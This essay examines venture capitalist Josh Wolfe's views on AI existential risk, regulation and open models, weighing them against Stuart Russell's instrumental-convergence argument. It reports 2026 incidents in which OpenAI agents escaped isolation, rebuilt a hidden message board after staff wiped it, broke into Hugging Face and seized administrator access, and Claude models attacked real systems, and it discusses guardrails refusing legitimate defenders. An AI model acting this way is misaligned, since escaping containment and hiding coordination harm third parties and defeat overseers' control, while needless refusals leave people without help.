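# Josh Wolfe's public views on AI risk, regulation and China

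## Who Josh Wolfe is and where the views are recorded

Josh Wolfe is an American venture capitalist and the co-founder and managing partner of Lux Capital, a New York firm that invests in young companies working in science, defense and artificial intelligence. He often comments on AI in letters to Lux's investors, interviews, social media posts and testimony to the US Congress. He doubts that AI threatens human survival, and he would rather rely on competition between many AI systems than on government regulation. He regards Chinese AI as a national security threat to the United States, a view that is at times hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for open technology.

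Wolfe earned a finance degree at Cornell and, before founding Lux, held jobs at two Wall Street firms, Merrill Lynch (capital markets) and Salomon Smith Barney (investment banking), according to a biography from iConnections, a networking company for investors. In 2000 he started Lux Capital with Peter Hébert and Robert Paull. He has also co-founded more than 20 companies, according to the firm's profile page, *Josh Wolfe*. An early one was Kurion, a nuclear-waste business founded in 2008 that helped with the cleanup after the Fukushima accident.

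In Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025), Wolfe recalled the struggle to raise $100 million for the firm's first institutional fund, which closed at $92.1 million. In January 2026, Lux raised $1.5 billion for its ninth fund, its largest to date, according to Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). A month later, in Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2025 Report*, Wolfe put the firm's total assets under management at $7 billion.

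### Lux's financial interest

Eight of Lux's companies are directly relevant to Wolfe's arguments about AI. Two of them make their money from open models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's trained weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed partner's. None of the eight is a large closed-model laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic, though Runway sells its own closed models. The policies in the table follow from what each company sells, not from positions the companies have taken.

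| Companies | Business | Policies that would help | Policies that would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Together AI | Sharing open models; renting out the computing to run them | Exemptions for open models; public money for open-source AI | Licenses for releasing weights; liability for what others do with a downloaded model |
| Runway, Sakana AI, Cognition, Physical Intelligence | Video generation; AI research in Japan; coding agents; AI for robots | Rules that bind only the largest laboratories; cheap access to rival suppliers' models | Testing and reporting duties that fall on small developers too; strict copyright rules for training data |
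| Anduril, Applied Intuition | Autonomous weapons; software for self-driving vehicles, including military ones | Larger defense budgets; purchases from newer contractors | Limits on autonomous weapons; a shift of military spending back to older systems |

In the February 2026 letter, Lux Capital valued its aerospace and defense investments at several billion dollars. Wolfe said Lux should fund American and allied suppliers partly because Chinese components turn up in drones on both sides of the battlefield. A harder line on China would not help every company in Lux's portfolio. Hugging Face distributes Chinese open models alongside American ones, so it would lose business if the Chinese models were banned.

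In Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026), Wolfe bet that the next trillion dollars of value in AI will go to companies that work out how to do without the largest data centers. His main example was Flourish, which Lux incubated and which has raised half a billion dollars to build AI that uses little power and keeps learning after training. If he is right, a rule that made giant data centers harder to build might well benefit Lux. Yet three months earlier Wolfe had attacked proposed moratoriums on new data centers in New York and other states, arguing that those states would lose innovation and growth. This is some evidence that he does not simply base his policy views on Lux's investments, but it is not very strong, because Together, another company in the portfolio, rents out computing and needs data centers.

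Wolfe has a financial interest in open models and defense, so his opinions on them should carry little weight beyond the reasons he gives. His investments are not proof that he holds these views because of the money, since someone who already believed in open models would also be likely to buy a stake in Hugging Face.

### Letters, testimony, interviews and posts

Investor letters make up the longest continuous record. Wolfe signs the letter that Lux sends each quarter to its limited partners, the institutions whose money it invests. Lux Capital's news lists show ten letters dated between 21 February 2024 and 21 May 2026, one for every quarter from the end of 2023 to the start of 2026. An earlier letter, from November 2023, set out the position on AI that this section ends with. At the end of August 2026, the May letter was still the newest on Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux*, although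 the second-quarter letter had appeared by 25 August in each of the two previous years. Wolfe may have written to investors about AI since then.

Wolfe writes the letters carefully, and they show what he is willing to put his name to, but they are also sales documents. Lux Capital's *Quarterly Letter Q3 2021* (2021) carried a notice allowing recipients to use it only to monitor or assess investments with Lux. The firm now puts its letters on its website, but it still writes them first for institutions deciding whether to give Lux more money. The letter that deplores data-center moratoriums also reports that Lux raised its ninth fund in three months, while the average firm needs nearly two years. AI policy is rarely the main subject, and a view on regulation may take up only a sentence or two. The letters cover the economy, the venture business and the state of science and technology, as the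 firm explained when it introduced Lux Capital's *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*, a podcast about one of them.

Wolfe's written testimony of 26 July 2023 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party deserves more weight than any other source for his views on China, because he prepared it for lawmakers, under his own name and for the official record. But it predates the turmoil at OpenAI that November and the January 2025 release of a powerful, cheap model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which alarmed American investors, including Wolfe.

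The most useful single source on AI risk is a conversation on Lux Capital's own podcast, *Techno-Pragmatism*. Wolfe mentions that Elon Musk had spoken at the *New York Times* DealBook conference "just yesterday", which dates the recording to 30 November 2023. The host, Danny Crichton, is Lux's partner for research and so a colleague of Wolfe's, though he does press Wolfe on engineered pandemics. Lux warns that nobody has verified the transcript, which once gives the firm's name as "Lox" and calls the biologist E. O. Wilson "Leo Wilson". It is reliable enough to show the general shape of Wolfe's arguments, but less reliable for his exact words.

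Wolfe often gives interviews to outside journalists and podcasters, mostly about markets. In September 2025 he discussed the AI boom on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast, including the startups whose best people leave for a rival while the investors and the remaining staff stay behind. *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe’s limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports on a June 2026 interview in which he described two scenarios he thinks unlikely but very consequential. In one, a fall in large technology stocks ends the dominance of index investing. In the other, to which he gave odds of about 10%, a fertilizer shortage leads to hunger at the edges of Europe, then economic crisis and the rise of far-right strongmen. Wolfe's motto is that failure comes from a failure to imagine failure, but neither scenario involves an AI disaster. That fits the doubts he had expressed in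 2023, though an omission from one short article is weak evidence.

Wolfe also posts on X, where a small share of his posts are about AI. His posts help date his reactions to events, but they are too short to give many of his reasons, and a single post is weak evidence of a settled policy position.

### November 2023

Lux presented its middle position at an unusually heated moment. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board said it dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid with it, but many people in Silicon Valley saw the dispute as being about existential risk, the risk that humanity perishes or permanently loses control of its future. Crichton described it that way on the podcast two weeks later. He said the safety-minded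 side wanted to stop before AI could take over the planet, while the other side saw a personal tutor for each of eight billion people. His account goes further than the board's stated reason, but it shows how the dispute looked from a venture firm at the time.

Governments had also joined the debate. In the preceding weeks, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and countries meeting in Britain had issued the Bletchley Declaration on AI's dangers. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Supporters of such measures often appealed to some version of the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrain a possibly catastrophic activity before anyone has proved the harm. Crichton feared that regulation would leave the world with three closed, government-backed systems. This is a worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they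 regulate, often by keeping rivals out.

The opposing movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its followers put the label in their Twitter handles. The investor Marc Andreessen had popularized its ideas that October with a manifesto for "techno-optimism", and Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had published an essay on the subject days before the podcast. Neither Wolfe nor Crichton used the label.

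### Techno-pragmatism

Lux uses the name "techno-pragmatism" for its position between e/acc and the calls to slow technology down. On the podcast, Wolfe said one camp drives at full speed and shames whoever stands in the way, while the other wants to brake because it sees disaster ahead. He called both absurd. He wants to keep moving, with close attention to the work at hand and restraint that comes from "criticism and error correction" rather than regulation.

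Wolfe said that if opening Pandora's box cannot be undone, precaution is a rational response to the fear of it. He objected that guarding against a very improbable catastrophe would also hold back treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and that some of the patients who died without them might have made the next discovery. His argument depends on the catastrophe being very improbable, which he asserted without putting a number on it. He also argued that people who expect ruin become resigned, and that resignation brings populists and strongmen who tear institutions down. That may be true of societies, but it fits the AI debate badly, because many of the people most worried about existential risk were working at AI companies at the time and had gone there because they expected enormous benefits if the technology could be made safe.

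Wolfe argued against the effective accelerationist (e/acc) movement that spreading technology freely is not a cure-all. He thinks it is fairly easy to predict which technologies will arrive, but very hard to predict what happens to a society once everyone uses them. In his view, e/acc overlooks those human consequences and draws attention away from more immediate tasks, such as curing disease, growing enough food and repairing trust in democratic institutions. He was also suspicious of the movement's appeal, because joining it lets people signal that they belong to the future and are "backable", meaning worth funding as founders. He is well placed to notice this because the signal is aimed at investors like him.

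The constructive half of Wolfe's position was "instrumental objectivity", the theme of the November 2023 letter. He said that anyone who wants to cure cancer first needs better microscopes, lasers and imaging, then machine-learning models that can interpret how proteins move, and then clinical trials, which can't be skipped however much computing power is available. He connected this with interest rates, saying that founders could raise money on a vision of the future while it was cheap, but had to show that something worked once it became expensive. This is a sensible description of how science gets done. It is also an investment thesis, and two of the toolmakers that Crichton praised in the same conversation, Eikon and Kallyope, are Lux companies.

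Wolfe uses "error correction" to mean what happens when rivals, journalists, watchdogs and dissenting scientists are free to point out mistakes. He thinks it requires many competing systems, so that nobody depends on a single one that may refuse a request. He considers this a likelier danger than a machine that wants to dominate people. He compared restraint to a car's seatbelt and mirrors, but the comparison works against him. American cars have seatbelts because federal rules have required them since 1968, and most drivers began to wear them only after states made it compulsory.

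On policy, then, Wolfe's techno-pragmatism is close to e/acc. In late 2023, he and a committed accelerationist would both have opposed an AI safety law. When he listed the motives behind e/acc, he agreed with its resistance to government regulation of AI and said that companies should regulate themselves. He was also sympathetic to its claim that a slowdown would hand the lead to China or Russia, and wanted more of the kind of competition in defense and space that had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He differs from the movement in temperament and in which problems he would tackle first.

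Wolfe may have become more optimistic about technology since 2023, when he mocked the "Pollyannas" of techno-utopia. In June 2026 he told Garfinkle that technology will always make life better because science compounds, but that people stay as envious and vain as they were in Shakespeare.

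## Whether AI could threaten humanity

Wolfe's fullest answer to the fear of existential risk takes up only a few minutes of the November 2023 podcast. In that conversation, published by Lux Capital, he argued roughly as follows:

1. People like to dominate each other. They chase status, money and acclaim, often at someone else's expense.
2. Machines have no such desire, because people program them and so decide what they seek.
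3. AI is therefore unlikely to try to rule humanity. The likelier trouble is "denial", when an AI system refuses to do what its user asks.
4. Denial is dangerous only if the user has nowhere else to go. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses can try Anthropic's model or Grok, and what remains is a "Kafkaesque nuisance", not a global threat.

The first premise is plainly true, but it weakens the conclusion. If people want to dominate each other, an AI that does whatever its owner asks is dangerous when its owner wants to rule. Crichton raised this on the podcast, borrowing from the novel *The Wizard of the Kremlin* the idea that perhaps people should fear robots that never rebel, since a dictator could rely on them completely. Wolfe replied that dictators silence their critics, and that open, competing systems let people correct errors. That is a fair point about dictators, but it doesn't explain what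 would stop an obedient AI from helping one, when it would be better for the AI to refuse.

Wolfe's two examples of denial were ChatGPT turning down a prompt and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, telling the astronaut Dave that it can't do what he asks. ChatGPT's refusal mostly reflects its developer's decision about what the product may do. HAL locks Dave out of the ship because he plans to disconnect it, which HAL judges would endanger the mission. By then it has killed the rest of the crew. HAL has no ambition to rule anyone, so it is an awkward example for Wolfe's argument that a machine without that ambition is at worst a nuisance.

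### LeCun's argument

Wolfe credited the point about domination to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. He has since put more weight on the difference between intelligence and ambition. He told the *Financial Times*, in remarks reported by Business Insider, that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate even among humans, and he cited Albert Einstein as evidence. In a post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he added that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He expects designers to make AI like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

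LeCun is right that an intelligent system need not be domineering, and the fact that the smartest species rules the planet is by itself a weak reason to fear AI. But a system without a drive to dominate might still be unsafe.

Wolfe said he was in LeCun's camp "at the moment", and he does not appear to have changed his mind in public since. LeCun has not changed his view either. In February 2026 he told a conference in India that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). As a separate reason not to worry, he said that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, only predict words and will never become superintelligent. Wolfe did not rely on that argument in 2023.

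### Fetching the coffee

The standard reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal may benefit from gaining resources and from not being stopped. Such a system needs no drive to seek power for its own sake, because power is useful for its other goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this to LeCun in an online exchange that began when LeCun shared his 2019 article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains the full exchange. Russell gave the example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* also discusses, of a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching it off, and the machine has a button that would disable the person. Russell said the machine would necessarily press the button as part of the best plan for fetching the coffee.

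An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 5% chance that the person switches the machine off first. If the machine leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.95 points. If pressing the button loses it 0.01 points in time, its score is 0.99. So the machine presses the button, and it would do so whenever the chance of being switched off was above 1%.

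LeCun answered that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. The designer could, for instance, deduct 0.1 points for disabling anyone. Pressing the button then yields 0.89, so the machine leaves the person alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 20%, leaving the person alone yields only 0.80, and the machine presses the button again. The penalty has to be large enough for every situation the machine encounters and cover every way of getting rid of the interference, including ones the designer never thought of.

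Russell's example describes the best plan for a machine with only one goal. Real AI systems are messier and do not always find the best plan. The incentive might also be too weak to matter, or the machine too feeble to act on it. Even so, the example shows that a machine with no desire to dominate might still try to take control. Wolfe would need another reason to expect that developers can give AI the right aims, and he did not offer one.

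### The 2026 incidents

In 2023 the argument over whether AI could threaten humanity was mostly about hypothetical machines. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet got online and broke into Hugging Face, the open-model platform in which Lux has a stake. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding the test's answers and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

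OpenAI published a longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many copies of a model, each running as a separate agent, were meant to work alone. They found a way to leave each other messages, and OpenAI's security team wiped the message board in early July without realizing what it was. The agents built another. Over the following days they shared out the work, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No human had told them to do any of this.

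Much of the account fits what Wolfe and LeCun would expect. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them, and OpenAI reported no sign that they wanted to rule anybody. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". The agents were also badly organized and got in each other's way. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Wolfe could reasonably call this an engineering failure of the sort that criticism and error correction are supposed to fix.

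Other findings support Russell. OpenAI wrote that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective", which is very close to what instrumental convergence predicts. This is weaker evidence that agents would resist being switched off, because OpenAI does not describe any agent trying to stop staff from shutting it down.

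This undermines the second premise, that people decide what machines seek. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. People chose the rewards but did not intend the habits those rewards produced. Agents also picked up aims from each other. One agent stopped because it recognized that the intrusion was unauthorized, then went ahead when another posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These systems seized control of other people's computers without anyone having hardwired a desire for domination into them.

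In September 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real outside systems, and the findings support Wolfe's position. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as serious.

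Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, with less comforting results. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had originally stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7, however, was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The lower rate suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though 30% is still high.

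The incidents mostly support Wolfe's view of what motivates AI systems, but they undermine the reassurance he takes from it. Although none came close to threatening humanity, they show that a system can do serious damage while pursuing a mundane goal, and sometimes for no benefit. Most of the OpenAI agents already had the right answer and kept going because they misunderstood how the test was graded. Wolfe recognizes this kind of danger in people, but his argument about AI considers only malice. In Lux Capital's letter for the third quarter of 2025, he cited the economist Carlo Cipolla's view that people underestimate stupidity more than malice, and wrote that the most dangerous actors are those "blundering confidently into ruin".

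The breach also produced a better example of denial than either of Wolfe's. Hugging Face's defenders could not use leading American models to investigate the attack because of the models' safety guardrails, The Stack reported. They turned to a Chinese model running on their own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Wolfe was right that refusals can hurt people with good reasons for asking and that an alternative helps. But a refusal during a break-in is much worse than a nuisance, and here the denial happened in the same week as the loss of control, which shows that both problems can exist at once.

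Wolfe does not appear to have commented publicly on the breach, even though it hit one of Lux's companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's July statement that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", not by one company working in secret. That is close to Wolfe's general outlook, but it is not his response to the breach.

### Bioterrorism and Valthos

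On the 2023 podcast, Crichton asked Wolfe to imagine someone using freely available AI and a home bioprinter to start an Ebola epidemic, and asked how anyone could prevent this without controlling the individual models.

Wolfe answered that such an attack was a "super low probability" event, and that if somebody could unlock a virus, others could unlock the vaccine. He expected charities, startups and perhaps international projects to take this on, and was "very optimistic" that they would find a counter to any threat. In the same answer, he objected that precaution delays cures. He pointed out that scientists had designed the COVID-19 vaccine in weeks or even days, compared with about five years for Ebola.

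He conceded that mass distribution "took longer". Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December, by which time countries had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. Testing, manufacturing and delivering the vaccine took most of the eleven months, and better AI design tools would do little to shorten those steps. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so a vaccine that arrives after several months may save many people and still come too late for millions. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against.

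Wolfe's point about delayed cures is a good objection to slowing all of AI down, but a much weaker one to narrow controls, such as training a model not to help people build pathogens. Those wouldn't affect most work on cancer or Alzheimer's. Narrow controls also have drawbacks. An imprecise filter could refuse a vaccine researcher, as guardrails blocked Hugging Face's defenders, and anyone who can modify an open model may be able to remove the filter. Wolfe didn't discuss any of this. When Crichton asked about preventing an epidemic, he talked about responding to one.

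Two years later Wolfe sounded considerably more worried. In the third-quarter 2025 letter he wrote that bioweapons had once been limited to states. He warned that AI models, open-source genetic design and biomanufacturing were now lowering the barrier, so that work once requiring hundreds of specialists in secure national laboratories could potentially be done by "a few independent individuals" with modest skills. He called synthetic pathogens a much graver threat than natural flu, and he no longer treated a remedy as more or less assured. He wrote that the old approach of slow defense against fast offense fails as invention speeds up, and that the best antidote is to develop countermeasures as fast as threats change.

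The letter used this threat to introduce Valthos, a biodefense company that Lux had just co-founded with Kathleen McMahon, formerly head of life sciences at the data company Palantir. Valthos works on detecting, monitoring and managing biological threats. Lux therefore has a financial reason to stress the danger of bioweapons, which conflicts with its interest in open models. Early detection addresses part of the weakness in Wolfe's 2023 answer, since an outbreak that doctors catch in its first week is far easier to contain. But early detection wouldn't speed up vaccine trials or manufacturing.

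If Wolfe is right that the barrier is falling, the description "super low probability" should be reconsidered. Suppose each person able to make a dangerous pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.1%. With 100,000, it is nearly 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a remote risk can become serious without anyone becoming more malicious. People do seem to be trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though attempts are not evidence that anyone came close to a working weapon.

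### Improbable disasters

Wolfe does not usually dismiss a disaster just because it is unlikely. Lux runs "Riskgaming" exercises, in which people play through scenarios built on low-probability, high-magnitude events. He told Garfinkle that he had taken his European food-crisis scenario to intelligence professionals, hoping they would refute it. Instead, they told him that Europe's next strongman was probably already alive and waiting. He found that chilling and kept talking about the scenario.

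On the 2023 podcast, Wolfe used nearly the same description, low probability and high magnitude, as a reason not to restrain AI. The two positions can be reconciled, because he likes to prepare for disasters by imagining them and funding countermeasures but dislikes preventing them by holding technology back. Valthos fits that pattern well. The approach is coherent for a threat that leaves survivors and time to respond, as most epidemics and food crises would.

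It works much less well for existential risk, because nobody can build the countermeasure afterwards. The stakes are also much larger. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. Wolfe might reply that the chance is far below 1%, and he may be right, but his argument about domination is too weak to justify treating it as zero. By his own standards, the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control deserves at least as much attention as he gives to a fertilizer shortage.

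### The dangers Wolfe does stress

Wolfe talks most about AI's social and economic dangers. In the same autumn 2025 letter he wrote that AI "may prove to be a deflationary scythe through white-collar work", and noted that shares in the consulting and research firms Accenture, Capgemini and Gartner had fallen by more than 30%. He was writing as an investor, though, and a few pages later he praised Lux companies that automate coding, legal work and customer support. The letter contains no proposal for helping people who lose their jobs.

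He has worried for longer about the loss of shared truth. In 2023 he expected new pressure from fake news in the coming year and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. He also feared that people were growing more hostile to each other behind their screens. When he appeared on the podcast *The Knowledge Project* in March 2025, the episode's description identified the greatest risk as our ability to separate truth from noise, not "AI itself". According to published notes on the conversation, he urged listeners to distrust AI-generated content because truth would become scarce as such content became abundant. He also worried that AI might gradually narrow how people write and think.

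These are reasonable worries, and events since 2023 have not made them look exaggerated. But according to the same notes, Wolfe also suggested that AI could supplement or even replace human judgment where fairness calls for more consistent decisions. If courts and benefit offices did this, a person the AI turned down could not try a different system, as a chatbot user can.

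## Government regulation and competition between AI systems

Wolfe's belief that a refused user can try another system also shapes his view of regulation. "We do not want to see regulation of AI systems done by government," he said on Lux Capital's November 2023 podcast. He wanted companies to regulate themselves by "basically doing the right thing", and added that he hadn't wanted regulation for search or software either. He did not say what self-regulation should involve, or what should happen to a company that did the wrong thing.

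Crichton brought up the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order, and thought governments were moving very quickly against harms that had not happened yet. Wolfe replied with a general case for open systems. His remarks show that he dislikes government rules for AI, but he did not discuss any of the three measures.

The comparison with software is weaker than it sounds, because American regulators check the software that flies aircraft and runs medical devices. Wolfe also accepts strict rules in biotechnology, where he attributed the need for clinical trials to "a regulatory apparatus" without objecting to it. He never explained why a model that might help someone design a pathogen should face less checking than a drug.

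### The competitor in the wings

Wolfe's main argument for leaving AI companies alone came from antitrust. By the time the Department of Justice pursues a dominant company, he said, "there's a competitor waiting in the wings". He had put it more strongly that July in Odd Lots' *An Early Investor in AI Explains How They’re Thinking About the Space*, saying it is "never the DOJ that disrupts the big company". His main example was Microsoft in the late 1990s, which he thought was disrupted by Google rather than the government.

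Recent history partly supports him. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. In 2025, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But "never" is too strong, since a government lawsuit broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. Microsoft is also a debatable example, because the government's case may have discouraged it from using Windows to shut Google out.

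Even if Wolfe is right about monopolies, his argument does not cover safety. A competitor can take customers from a company whose product is poor or overpriced, but AI can also harm people who never chose the product. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not have protected itself by switching to another supplier.

Wolfe's argument also depends on there being more challengers than his own account of the industry suggests. In the July 2023 interview, he said he hoped Washington would let large technology companies buy startups again, because investors might stop funding startups they could not sell. In April 2024, in Odd Lots' *Lux Capital's Josh Wolfe on Investing in Robotics*, he described how Microsoft had paid to license technology from the AI startup Inflection and hired its leaders. He called this a clever way of "skirting FTC and DOJ oversight"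 and predicted that "the big are going to get bigger". If large companies can absorb promising rivals, with or without a formal purchase, there may be no challengers left.

### Error correction and the new state laws

Wolfe's phrase "criticism and error correction" comes from Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2023 Report*, the letter on which the podcast was based. He contrasted it with regulation only on the podcast. In the letter he wrote that closed, centralized systems "trend to authoritarianism", while open ones that welcome criticism "trend to truth". His example was Hugging Face, where researchers worldwide can correct a model's weights.

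This works well for ordinary flaws. If an open model translates badly, someone can publish a better version, and most users will be glad to have it. It works less well for dangerous flaws, because a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the dangerous behavior can keep using those.

Critics also have to find out that something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish detailed accounts of their 2026 incidents, but a more secretive company might not have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks, and to report incidents within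 72 hours.

Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Companies still write their own safety frameworks, so much self-regulation remains, but they must publish the frameworks and can face fines. Wolfe highly values watchdogs and dissenters, so he has good reason to like these laws, which give critics published frameworks to examine. He does not appear to have commented on either law.

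### What happens after a refusal

Wolfe said that a closed, dominant AI system without competition "would be a danger to humanity". He had OpenAI in mind and wanted it to have many rivals, including open models such as Meta's Llama, but he did not want to kill the company.

This remedy works for needless refusals but fails in other cases. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, and it refuses because the question looks like one about an overdose. If each system wrongly refuses 5% of such questions, independently of the others, then one nurse in 20 gets no answer when there is only one system, but only one in 8,000 gets no answer when there are three to try. Competition also discourages needless refusals, because a developer that annoys nurses will lose them as customers.

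Suppose someone asks how to make a virus more contagious, and each system rightly refuses 95% of the time. With one system, the person has a 5% chance of getting help. If the systems refuse independently, the chance rises to 40% with ten systems and 64% with twenty. Developers train real systems in similar ways, so the actual figures would be lower. But a determined attacker would go straight to the most permissive system. Wolfe expected that Grok would "almost definitely say yes". He meant this as reassurance, but if one system agrees to a dangerous request, the attacker gets help even if all the others refuse.

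Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a respectable argument on Wolfe's side in July 2023. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably backfire, and warned that such rules would concentrate power. He wanted to weigh defending society against "empowering society to defend itself". His argument is a good reason not to let a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI.

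It is a weaker reason to oppose a common minimum, under which every developer refuses a short list of requests, such as help with weapons that could kill thousands, and competes on everything else. Developers could agree on the list voluntarily, but a company that dropped its filter would win customers among the honest researchers whom other companies' filters turn away. A law could remove that advantage, though it would be hard to enforce on open models. Wolfe's remedy suits the great majority of requests, but it fails for the few where complying even once could be catastrophic.

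### Regulatory capture

Wolfe does not appear to have publicly accused the leading AI laboratories of wanting regulation in order to keep rivals out, as investors who oppose AI regulation often do. He came closest in June 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, when he said that the heads of the largest technology companies had paid homage to President Trump "hoping to escape DOJ, FTC, or antitrust scrutiny". That complaint was about powerful companies avoiding regulation rather than seeking it. Crichton's fear of three government-backed systems is closer to the usual accusation, but Wolfe did not repeat it.

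The economist Joshua Gans made the argument in full in *The thing about AI I am worried about*, where he compared a licensing requirement to a moat filled with crocodiles. A successful startup would have to get through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a license. Antitrust law could not remove the barrier because the government would have created it. Compliance costs also favor large companies, since a $5 million safety review is negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin a startup that has raised $8 million.

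The investor Bill Gurley made a similar case in September 2023, arguing that established companies were criticizing open-source AI to the government because it threatened them (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). A year later, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill. They supported its goals but feared that it would harm open-source developers, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly meet this objection, because their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exclude most startups of the kind Lux funds.

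Complaints of regulatory capture can also serve the interests of those who make them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questions the sincerity of some companies and investors who complain of capture, and its examples include Yann LeCun and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue. The paper defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so weak rules can qualify as easily as strict ones. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and one example of capture was leaving the industry to regulate itself, which is the policy Wolfe recommends. However, most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured so far.

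In 2026 the argument centered on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation for the most powerful models. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025 and that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended it. Sacks repeated the charge the next summer on the podcast *All-In*, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. That is hearsay, and even if true, it would be better evidence of Amodei's ambitions than of whether a given law is wise.

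Amodei replied on X that it was a "false choice" to pit regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands against wide distribution. He said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a check on corporate power, though he did not fully agree with them. Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals to the voluntary climate plans of oil companies, which kept lobbying against laws they disliked, though it granted that there were real differences.

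Lawmakers need some help from the industry. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, said governments are so short of AI expertise that they often don't know what to ask. The danger of capture is a reason to examine what a bill would cost small developers and whether it would prevent serious harm, but not to reject every bill that a large company supports. Drug trials favor large pharmaceutical companies, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

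### Data-center moratoriums

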